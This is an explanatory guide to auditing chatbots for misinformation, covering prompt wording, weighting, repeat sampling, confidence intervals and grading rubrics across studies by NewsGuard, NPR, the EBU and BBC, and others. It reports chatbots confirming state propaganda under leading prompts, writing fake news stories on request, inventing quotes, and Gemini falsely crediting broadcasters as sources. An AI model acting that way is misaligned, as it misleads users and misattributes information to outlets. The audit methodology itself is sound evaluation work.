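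NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread because that is when they can do the most damage. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argues that people are most likely to turn to chatbots during breaking news, and that a later test would measure something else because debunks would have appeared by then. That is a good reason to test early, but nobody can repeat the test. An auditor can partly make up for this by saving the full answers, recording how old each claim was, and asking the same questions again a month later.

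### How often people ask

Public data give some support to Google's objection that queries like NPR's are "rare". *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% contained anything political, on a broad definition that included benefits, courts and immigration forms. In WildChat, the largest of its three datasets, 3.3% of conversations were political and 4.8% of those concerned elections and voting, or about one in 630 of all WildChat conversations. Questions about one particular false story must be far rarer.

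But a tiny share of chatbot use can still involve a lot of people. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If, hypothetically, one message in 100,000 were about a false story in the news, ChatGPT would get 180,000 such messages a week.

Auditors can use the same data to weight topics. To get a weighted failure rate, they multiply each topic's failure rate by its share of real questions and add up the results. In WildChat, government services made up 18.7% of political conversations, almost four times the share for elections. An audit of civic information that asks mostly about elections therefore gives them far too much weight if it is meant to measure everyday use. The topics in CitizenQuery-UK, such as benefits and taxes, may be closer to what people need.

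The weights won't be precise. WildChat users agreed to have their conversations published, which may have discouraged them from asking about private matters, and Zu warns against treating the shares as estimates for all users. Usage also changes over time and differs between countries. Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use in the study that United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that, among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, Brazilians had the highest share of conversations about health and self-care and the lowest about programming.

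The categories are also too coarse to settle the dispute with Google. "Elections and voting" includes questions about when the polls close and about a fabricated ballot scandal, and Zu's classification counts fact-checking as part of information seeking. The chatbot companies could work out how often people ask about circulating falsehoods, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that they publish aggregate usage data. Until the companies publish such data, auditors can report a separate failure rate for each topic and type of claim, so that readers can apply their own weights.

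### Which statements in the answer to check

Once the chatbot has answered, the auditor has to decide which of its statements to check. They can check only the central claim, every factual statement, or only the statements they judge worth checking. To see how much this matters, imagine that a voter in June 2024 asked whether the British general election was on 4 July. The following answer is invented:

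"Yes, the general election is on 4 July. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it on 25 May. Polling stations are open from 7am to 9pm. Voters will elect 650 MPs. John Swinney leads the Scottish National Party. It promises to be a fascinating contest."

The answer contains two errors. In fact, Sunak called the election on 22 May, and polling stations closed at 10pm. In the table, "worth checking" means a voter might act on the statement.

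| Statement | Correct? | Central claim only | Every factual statement | Worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The election is on 4 July | Yes | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Sunak is prime minister | Yes | – | Checked | – |
| Sunak called the election | Yes | – | Checked | – |
| The call came on 25 May | No | – | Checked | – |
| Polling stations open at 7am | Yes | – | Checked | Checked |
| Polling stations close at 9pm | No | – | Checked | Checked |
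| Voters will elect 650 MPs | Yes | – | Checked | – |
| Swinney leads the Scottish National Party | Yes | – | Checked | – |
| The contest will be fascinating | Opinion | – | – | – |
| **Errors** | | **0 of 1** | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **1 of 3 (33%)** |

An auditor who checks only the central claim would pass this answer, although it could lead someone who finishes work at nine to think they had missed the vote. NPR and the Reuters Institute both graded mainly on the central claim. The institute's researchers tried to check the other statements too, but some answers were too long and some statements were impossible to verify. Deciding which claim is central also takes judgement. When the researchers asked who the major party leaders were, ChatGPT named three correctly but gave Humza Yousaf, who had resigned, as leader of the Scottish National Party. They marked the answer incorrect but acknowledged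 that a more lenient rater might have called it partially correct.

Full Fact also counted errors outside the central claim. Grok correctly said that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, hadn't banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. But it also falsely said that Mamdani had accused the UK of losing its moral compass. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok dropped the invented remark but wrongly said that Mamdani wasn't mayor of New York. An auditor who checked only the central claim would have recorded two correct answers.

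Checking every statement can make an answer look better than it is. In NPR's test, Meta AI's answer included the false claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. Six paragraphs in, the answer included a caveat that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count the answer as a debunk because it affirmed the false story. An auditor grading each statement might have credited the caveat and any accurate background, and reported a fairly low error rate for an answer that misled the reader on the one thing they had asked.

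Raters who check only the claims that matter may disagree about which ones those are. Even professional fact-checkers seldom choose the same statements. A written rule helps. For voting questions, the rule could be to check every date, time, place, document and eligibility condition, and to skip background about politicians.

### Splitting answers automatically

Splitting thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so many researchers use language models to do it. FActScore (2023) made this approach popular. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares each with a reference text such as a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of facts the reference supports. SAFE (2024) checks the facts with web searches instead, so a true statement missing from one article can still pass. Later variants include VeriScore and OpenFActScore.

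Majithia and colleagues adapted both methods for CitizenQuery-UK. Their software first sets aside refusals. A language model then splits each remaining answer into claims and the reference answer into facts, and checks the claims against the facts. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a chatbot needs high precision and high recall to score well. The 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 when they were given no examples to copy. They rarely refused, and their answers contained on average 5 to 17 more claims than the reference answers.

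How the software splits an answer into claims affects the answer's error rate. If it treated each sentence of the invented election answer as one claim, two of the five factual sentences would be wrong, an error rate of 40%. Splitting the sentences into eight facts reduces the rate to 25%, because the correct opening time no longer shares a claim with the wrong closing time. Majithia and colleagues found that their software generally identified two or three more claims per text than human annotators did. If it found 11 claims in the election answer, still with two errors, the rate would fall to 18%.

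This bias probably doesn't cancel out completely, although the researchers argue that it does because the software splits the reference answers in the same way. Suppose the reference for the election question contains ten facts in six sentences and includes everything the chatbot got right. With atomic facts, precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/10, which gives a score of 0.67. With whole sentences, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/6, which gives a score of 0.55. The scores differ even though the software treats both texts alike, because finer splitting gives the chatbot credit for the correct half of each partly wrong sentence. Two auditors who use different splitting software therefore can't compare their scores directly, even if they test the same answers against the same reference. They would first need to run both programs on a shared sample of answers and see how far the scores differ.

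## Writing the prompts and deciding how often to ask them

After choosing a claim, an auditor has to word it as a prompt, choose each chatbot's version and settings, and decide how many times to ask. The wording alone can raise a chatbot's failure rate from 10% to 80%.

### One claim, three prompts

In March 2026 a Russian influence campaign spread a false story that typhus had broken out on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. The story was one of ten false claims about the Iran war that NewsGuard tested on Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The table gives the results from *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026). The example prompts are illustrations, not NewsGuard's wording, and the counts cover all ten claims.

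| Type | Example prompt | Falsehoods repeated, English | Falsehoods repeated, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Has there been a typhus outbreak on the *Charles de Gaulle*? | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | How many sailors caught typhus on the *Charles de Gaulle*? | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | Write a breaking news story about the typhus outbreak on the *Charles de Gaulle*. | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

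After neutral prompts in English, Le Chat repeated only one claim, that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". But when NewsGuard asked a leading question about the typhus story, Le Chat confirmed the outbreak and cited a website from the Pravda network. NewsGuard's overall figure for English, 50%, averages three very different rates, so it doesn't describe what any one kind of user would get.

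The rate for malign prompts also measures a different kind of failure. One of these prompts asked for a news story about Iranian air defences shooting down an American fighter jet, and Le Chat wrote it. The person who typed the prompt got what they wanted and wasn't misled, though readers of the story might be. The rate is therefore useful to someone worried about propagandists using chatbots, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of how often chatbots misinform their own users.

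Wording also affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for ISD, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, which produced 100 answers each to neutral, leading and malign prompts. The chatbots cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral prompts, 18% for leading ones and 24% for malign ones. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malign prompts as for neutral ones, while Grok cited about as many for each type. The choice of prompts can therefore change both the overall rate and how chatbots compare with one another.

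Some of the gap ISD found may come from differences in what the questions asked about. Its neutral question about refugees asked how European states support them. The malign one, supposedly from a journalist, asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks or assassinations. Reputable outlets have probably published far less about such plots, so a chatbot would find different pages even if tone had no effect. NewsGuard avoids most of this problem by keeping the claim the same in all three prompts.

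### Health questions written to strain chatbots

The *BMJ Open* study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten questions on each. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers modelled the questions on common health queries but also designed them to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. Two experts rated each answer. They found 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

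The researchers say their adversarial approach may have inflated these rates, but it is hard to tell by how much. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists several questions that NewsGuard would probably class as neutral, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" Others contain an assumption. For example, "Which supplements are best for overall health?" invites a chatbot to recommend supplements, even if most people don't need any.

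Question format made a large difference. Experts rated 32% of answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which usually had one correct answer. Including somewhat problematic answers, the rates were 59% and 40%. Open questions typically asked for a list, and each extra item is another chance for bad advice.

Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science writing in ScienceAlert, thinks more neutral wording would have produced fewer errors. He also points out that most people don't word their health questions carefully, so the test may be closer to real use than the term "adversarial" suggests. Both points could be right. The error rate in everyday use depends on how many questions contain a bad assumption, which the study didn't measure.

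A later test of vaccine information gave much better results. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions from a government information website. The chatbots got between 86% and 98% right. In the *BMJ Open* study, about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer, the two topics on which chatbots did best, were problematic. Chatbots may have improved between February 2025 and March 2026, but these two results can't show it, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than questions designed to draw out bad advice.

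### How the mix of prompts sets the headline

NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug" because it has seen all three kinds of user in practice. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally, as an auditor does by writing one prompt of each type per claim and averaging the results.

The next table shows how much the weights matter. All the rates and weights in it are invented.

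| Prompt type | Failure rate | Contribution with equal weights | Contribution with weights of 90%, 9% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3% | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Leading | 20% | 6.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Malign | 45% | 15.0 points | 0.45 points |
| **Overall** | | **22.7%** | **5.0%** |

The chatbot gives the same answers in both cases, but its failure rate is more than four times as high with equal weights. Malign prompts account for two-thirds of the 22.7%. An auditor who used only neutral and leading prompts in equal numbers, as NPR did, would report 11.5%.

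Applying the 90%, 9% and 1% weights to Le Chat's English results reduces its failure rate from 50% to about 15%. But 9 of those 15 points come from the single neutral prompt that Le Chat failed, so passing it would have reduced the weighted rate to about 6%. Reweighting therefore can't fix an audit with only ten neutral prompts. An auditor who wants to estimate errors in ordinary use needs many more neutral prompts than malign ones. Publishing a separate rate for each prompt type also helps, as it does for topics.

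### Settings that change the answer

The same prompt can get different answers from products with the same name. The French armed forces use a customised version of Le Chat that can't access the internet, while NewsGuard tested the free version, which can. The military version can't pick up last week's propaganda from a fake news site or look up last week's corrections, so the armed forces can learn very little about their own chatbot from NewsGuard's results.

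When web search is on, the result depends on what the search finds. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how researchers gave models summaries of fact-checks from the American site PolitiFact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set-up scored 0.90 with the summaries, compared with 0.27 without them. This is an extreme case, because a summary of a fact-check on the same claim would give the model the verdict. But it suggests that auditors should save the sources a chatbot cites, so they can tell whether it found bad pages or misread good ones.

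Auditors also have to choose between testing the app that people use and testing the programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of prompts automatically. An app may add the company's hidden instructions, turn on web search or choose the model for the user. A test through the API may include none of these, so its results may not apply to the app. Even two consumer products from one company can differ. When the British consumer group Which? put the same questions to Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot, AI Overviews did better on law, health and diet, and Gemini did better on money, travel and consumer rights.

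Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Google researchers tested its effect on sets of simple puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 reliably solved 35% of the sets at the low setting and 68% at the maximum. Paid subscriptions often offer stronger models or longer reasoning, so an auditor who tests only paid versions may find fewer errors than most users encounter.

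Evidence on the effect of language is mixed. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots repeated false claims or failed to respond more than half the time. ISD found that language made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian state sources, but it didn't test in Russian or Chinese. According to Blachez, Le Chat repeated more falsehoods in English (58%) than in French (40%) in July 2025. In April 2026 the order was reversed, at 50% and 57%. The July claims were about France and its president, so French-language debunks may have been easier to find. The April difference was two answers and could easily be due to chance.

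Location can change which answer is correct. Full Fact found that several models gave a single answer to questions about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If the prompt doesn't say where the user lives, the auditor has to decide in advance whether a correct answer must mention all four nations. ISD created new accounts for its audit and used virtual private networks so that its researchers appeared to be in the country whose language they were using.

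A new account also removes the influence of earlier conversations. But real users often build up to a question, which can weaken a chatbot's resistance. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes three studies that found models vulnerable to gradual, sympathetic or manipulative questioning. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every prompt gets results that are easier to compare, but misses failures that appear only after several turns.

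The date of the test matters too. The *BMJ Open* study appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Auditors can make their results easier to check by publishing the exact model, subscription, language, location and time for each answer.

### Small changes in wording

Researchers noticed early on that results could depend on how they phrased a question. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* reported that in a 2023 test on 11 vaccine myths from the World Health Organization, ChatGPT misinterpreted one question, which made up 9% of the result.

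Instructions about format can also affect accuracy. Developers often put a few sample answers in a prompt to show a model what they want. When CitizenQuery-UK did this, the models wrote less and became less accurate, according to the Open Data Institute. An auditor who adds samples, or an instruction such as "answer yes or no", to make grading easier may therefore be testing answers that ordinary users never see.

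Kelly and colleagues provide recent evidence from much stronger models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on the same question. On one spatial question, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 attempts on the other three questions in that family.

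An auditor who had written only the hard version would have concluded that the models lacked the skill, even though they appeared to have it on every other version. Rewording a question about a news story may matter less, because some of the changes here also altered the correct answer. Auditors can check by writing two or three neutral versions of some of their claims and comparing the results.

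### Asking the same question again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question twice and get a right answer and a wrong one. An auditor who asks once can't tell whether a wrong answer was a rare slip or what the chatbot nearly always says.

Full Fact's benchmark, published in October 2026, tests this by putting the same questions to leading models every day. Over the first ten weeks, Full Fact staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. In a handful of cases, models gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Models also repeatedly gave out-of-date information, sometimes because they failed to account for a change in a policy or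 figure.

Repeating a prompt daily shows how much the answers vary but not why. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have varied by chance, received an update overnight or found a new web page. Asking several times within an hour, and again the next day, would help separate chance from the other two causes. A chatbot could also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by giving the same outdated benefit rate every day for ten weeks.

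Kelly and colleagues combined accuracy and consistency in one measure. A model passes a family only if it answers each of its four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers estimate the chance of this from six attempts at each question. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts scores 83% for a single try. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers exclude the wrong one, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%.

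The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average passed only 86% of families. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 percentage points on a single try and by 29 points when it had to be right every time. A company that plans to use a chatbot unsupervised for the same task thousands of times should care more about the stricter measure.

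These rates don't apply to news or civic information, because the questions are mostly about logic and images, the models couldn't search the web, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The pattern of errors does carry over. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions, some of which they got wrong on every attempt. Users might catch a random error by asking again, but not an error that the chatbot makes every time.

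### Why repeats don't replace claims

Repeating prompts is cheap, so it is an easy way to make an audit look large. Suppose an auditor asks 13 prompts 32 times each and collects 416 answers, the number in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. If a chatbot tends to get a given prompt either right every time or wrong every time, most of those answers add little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

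design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0 means that answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 means that they are all right or all wrong. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5. The 416 answers then carry as much information as 416 / 16.5 ≈ 25 independent ones.

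The auditor could have spent the same effort on more prompts. Each row of this table has 416 answers and assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 32 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 52 | 8 | 4.5 | 92 |
| 104 | 4 | 2.5 | 166 |
| 416 | 1 | 1 | 416 |

Further repeats would hardly help, because at this correlation 13 prompts can't give more information than 26 independent answers (13 divided by 0.5), however many times the auditor asks them.

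The true correlation may well be higher than 0.5. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering one of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try, and a 97.5% chance of doing so four times out of four. It was therefore either always right or always wrong on almost every question, which implies a correlation above 0.8. At 0.8, the 416 answers would provide only as much information as about 16 independent answers. Chatbots that search the web for breaking news may answer less consistently, so an auditor should estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

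All this applies to generalized accuracy. An auditor who needs only benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on a fixed set of questions, should repeat those questions. For most audits, three or four repeats of each prompt are probably enough to reveal inconsistent answers, and any remaining budget is better used to test new claims. New prompts about the same claims help less, because a chatbot that has found a bad source may use it to answer all of them.

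### What thirty prompts can show

Suppose that in one of NewsGuard's rounds, one chatbot fails 3 of its 30 prompts (10%) and another fails 5 (17%). This is very weak evidence that the second chatbot is wrong almost twice as often.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true failure rate. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works fairly well for small samples. For a failure share *p* among *n* answers, its limits are

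[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 failures in 30, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%, and for 5 in 30 from about 7% to 34%. The ranges mostly overlap. That doesn't prove the two chatbots are equally accurate, but comparing them directly doesn't show a difference either. If they were equally accurate and had eight failures between them, chance would produce a gap of two or more failures about 70% of the time. The second chatbot would have to fail 11 prompts for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

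These calculations treat the 30 prompts as independent, but NewsGuard's prompts cover only ten claims. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and 30 answers would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The intervals would then widen to about 3% to 31% and 6% to 39%.

Some published audits are smaller still. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots with 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT and Perplexity gave none. Even a difference of four to zero could be due to chance. If two equally accurate chatbots had four failures between them, all four would come from the same chatbot about 9% of the time. A chatbot with no failures in 11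 answers may also still make mistakes, since the Wilson interval for its failure rate extends to 26%.

To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 17% one, an auditor would need about 400 independent answers from each chatbot. Fewer are often enough if the auditor gives every chatbot the same prompts and compares the answers prompt by prompt, because every chatbot then faces the same hard claims. The auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate with a clustered bootstrap, as Kelly and colleagues did with their families of questions. A computer draws claims at random from the audit, with repetition allowed, and keeps all the answers to each claim together. It recalculates the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only ten claims, even this range is likely to be too narrow.

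## Writing the grading rubric

After collecting the answers, the auditor has to decide which ones failed. The rubric can change the result as much as the questions do. In the EBU and BBC study, the failure rate for the same 2,709 answers is 81%, 45% or 20%, depending on which flaws count.

### The four parts of a rubric

In 2025 ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change had intensified about one event in nine. But according to ChatGPT's source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of these events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. To grade this answer, a rater needs a rubric with four parts.

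The criteria are the qualities the rater judges. A rater who judges only accuracy might pass the answer because both numbers come from the source, while one who also judges context would fail it for leaving out the 29. Each criterion needs a scale, which can range from pass or fail to marks out of 20. The severity threshold is the point on that scale at which a flaw counts as a failure. The EBU set its main threshold between inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader" and those that could.

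The last part of the rubric is a rule for combining the criteria into one verdict. The auditor can fail an answer that fails any criterion, average the scores, or require a pass on accuracy and report the rest separately. Under the first rule, each added criterion can raise the failure rate. If answers fail each criterion 10% of the time, independently of the others, the failure rate is 10% with one criterion, 41% with five (1 − 0.9^5), and 52% with seven. Forum AI's 90% came from a combined verdict of this kind.

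### How the EBU and BBC graded the news

The EBU and BBC took 30 core questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose questions on which most of the participating broadcasters had published something, and didn't try to trick the assistants. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They prefixed the questions with a request for their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

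A team of 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They had five criteria: accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotes), sourcing, telling opinion from fact, context, and editorialisation, which means adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. They rated each criterion "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They graded each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later events didn't affect the grade.

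Project teams then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right label. The EBU doesn't describe an equally thorough check of the answers that journalists had passed, so this step probably corrected more false alarms than missed errors.

The published counts give at least seven possible headlines. The 48% and 17% come from adding up the counts for the four assistants.

| What counts as a failure | Share of the 2,709 answers |
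|---|---|
| Any issue on any criterion | 81% |
| Any inaccuracy, even a minor one (apart from quotes) | 48% |
| A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant accuracy issue, including quotes | 20% |
| A significant accuracy issue, apart from quotes | 17% |
| A significant lack of context | 14% |

The 81% figure includes answers whose only flaw was minor, so it is a poor measure of how often assistants mislead people. The 45% figure is roughly how often an editor at a public broadcaster would seriously object to an answer. The 20% figure is closest to what most people mean by "wrong". On accuracy alone, counting minor inaccuracies as well as significant ones raises the failure rate from 17% to 48%.

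### How sourcing put Gemini last

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Almost all of these answers had a sourcing problem.

| Assistant | Accuracy, apart from quotes | Sourcing | Context | Any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

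*Share of answers with a significant issue, from the EBU's counts.*

Gemini would have come first if the study had covered only general accuracy. Its small lead disappears when quotes are included, because it got quotes wrong more often than the others. With quotes included, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini was therefore about as accurate as its rivals, which the 76% figure alone doesn't show.

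The study's rubric made Gemini's sourcing look especially bad. Any answer without a direct link automatically counted as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a well-known fact didn't need a link to NOS. That answer would count as having a significant sourcing issue even if it were entirely accurate.

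The other feature was the prefix, which requested the broadcaster's sources. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster with phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different outlet or to nothing at all. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request "in form (words) only". False credits harm broadcasters' reputations if the information is wrong. But most people don't ask for a particular broadcaster's sources, so they may see false credits much less often.

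Including Gemini also raised the study's overall share of answers with a significant issue from about 34% to 45%. Gemini gave a quarter of the answers but more than 40% of those with a significant issue.

### Why 51%, 37% and 45% aren't a trend

The BBC had run a first round on its own in December 2024, in which 45 journalists graded 362 answers to news questions. They found significant issues in 51% of answers and at least some issues in 91%. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, led with the "nine out of ten" figure. The headline was correct, but a reader could easily take that figure as the share of inaccurate answers. By the BBC's counts, about 72% of answers contained at least one inaccuracy and 31% contained a significant one.

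In the second round, the BBC's journalists found significant issues in 37% of the 237 answers they graded, down from 51% in the first. Both figures are for the BBC alone, while the 45% covers 22 broadcasters working in 14 languages, whose individual rates ranged from 26% to 67%. Someone who compares the 45% with the BBC's earlier 51% will underestimate the BBC's improvement, and may think the assistants got worse if they compare it with the 37%. The 37% also includes extra questions that the BBC added, while the 45% covers only the core questions.

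Even the fall from 51% to 37% is hard to interpret. The first round had seven criteria, including impartiality and how well the answer represented BBC content, so an answer had more ways to fail. The BBC also chose questions for people who wanted to understand a topic in depth, while the second round included simple factual questions, such as who the Pope is. The EBU had to set the core questions further in advance, so fewer covered fast-moving stories, which assistants tend to handle badly. But the first round used paid versions of three assistants and the second used only free ones, which may have hidden some improvement.

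The EBU says the comparison can at least show the direction of change, which seems fair. Much of the improvement was in areas other than accuracy. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

### Three questions instead of a scale

NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on state-backed false stories, and graded the answers without severity levels. As in the monastery example, NPR asked three yes-or-no questions about each answer, one each for its opening, analysis and conclusion. It labeled an answer "muddled" if the results were a mix of yes and no.

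Yes-or-no questions are easier to apply than a scale, because the rater doesn't have to judge how serious a flaw is. However, the muddled category covers six of the eight possible combinations of yes and no. An answer that opens vaguely but then exposes the story as a fake is muddled, and so is one that repeats the story and makes a single sound remark about its source. Both count as failures in the headline figure, although the first would leave most readers correctly informed.

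NPR graded the AI summaries that appear above search results in the same way. Google's summaries usually debunked the false stories, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Ordinary search results have no opening or conclusion to grade, so to compare them with chatbots, NPR counted only cases in which nothing challenged the false story. For a results page, that meant checking every relevant link, so raters needed a definition of "relevant". A link counted if it dealt with the claim or the people and events in it, or gave broader context. It didn't count if it was about a different event, or if it predated the event and gave no broader context.

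The same chatbot answers have two failure rates. One measures how often chatbots fall short of a full debunk, and the other measures how they compare with search engines.

### One answer under five rules

Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France shows how much the rule can matter. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated *Le Point*, and Meta AI attributed the video's story to the magazine itself. The caveat that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end.

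Only the first verdict in the table is NPR's own. The others illustrate how a rater might apply each rule, and the marks in the last row are invented.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NPR's three questions | Failure | The opening affirms the story; the answer is muddled if the caveat counts as accurate analysis, and otherwise a complete fail |
| NewsGuard's regular audits | Failure | Repeating a false claim counts as misinformation even with a warning |
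| EBU's combined verdict | Failure | Significant issues with accuracy and sourcing |
| Pass if the answer expresses any doubt | Pass | The sixth paragraph expresses doubt |
| Five criteria, 20 marks each | 55 out of 100 | Accuracy 5, honesty 10, relevance 12, clarity 16, ethical responsibility 12 |

Google objected to NPR's grading because many of the "so-called 'failed' responses provided useful context and links". DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. They have a point, since a user who reads to the end of Meta AI's answer learns that the story lacks official confirmation, unlike a user whose answer has no caveat. But NPR found that the AI summaries in search engines, unlike chatbots, tended not to combine a false story with a helpful caveat, so the objection is weaker for Google's AI Overviews than for its Gemini chatbot.

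Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that late caveats are better than none. But he doubted that they excuse an answer if the user has to "scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach them. Whether he is right depends on how far people read, which the test didn't measure. An auditor could show some people the caveat in the first paragraph and others the same caveat in the sixth, then ask both groups whether they believe the story. Without that evidence, it seems sensible to fail an answer that opens by affirming a falsehood. The auditor can also record where the first correction appears, so readers who prefer a more lenient rule can recalculate the result.

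### Marks and averages

In 2026 the consumer group Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to five AI tools and marked each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. Gemini averaged 68%, Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 63%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 60% each. Google objected that 15 queries were too few to be representative.

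Accuracy counts for only a fifth of the total in this scheme. An answer that got everything wrong could still score 80 out of 100 if it were honest, relevant, clear and responsible. That is unlikely in practice, because raters would probably take marks off elsewhere too, but good presentation can still make up for factual errors. Chatbots with different weaknesses can also get the same average. ChatGPT and Perplexity tied overall, but ChatGPT scored higher for ethical responsibility (54% to 47%) and Perplexity scored higher for honesty.

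Perplexity came joint last in 2026 but top in an earlier test. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Which? ran the earlier test in September 2025, asking six tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Perplexity's ranking may have changed because the 2026 test covered only money, because the tools had changed, or because the criteria had. The 2025 test gave usefulness its own mark and didn't include honesty as a criterion.

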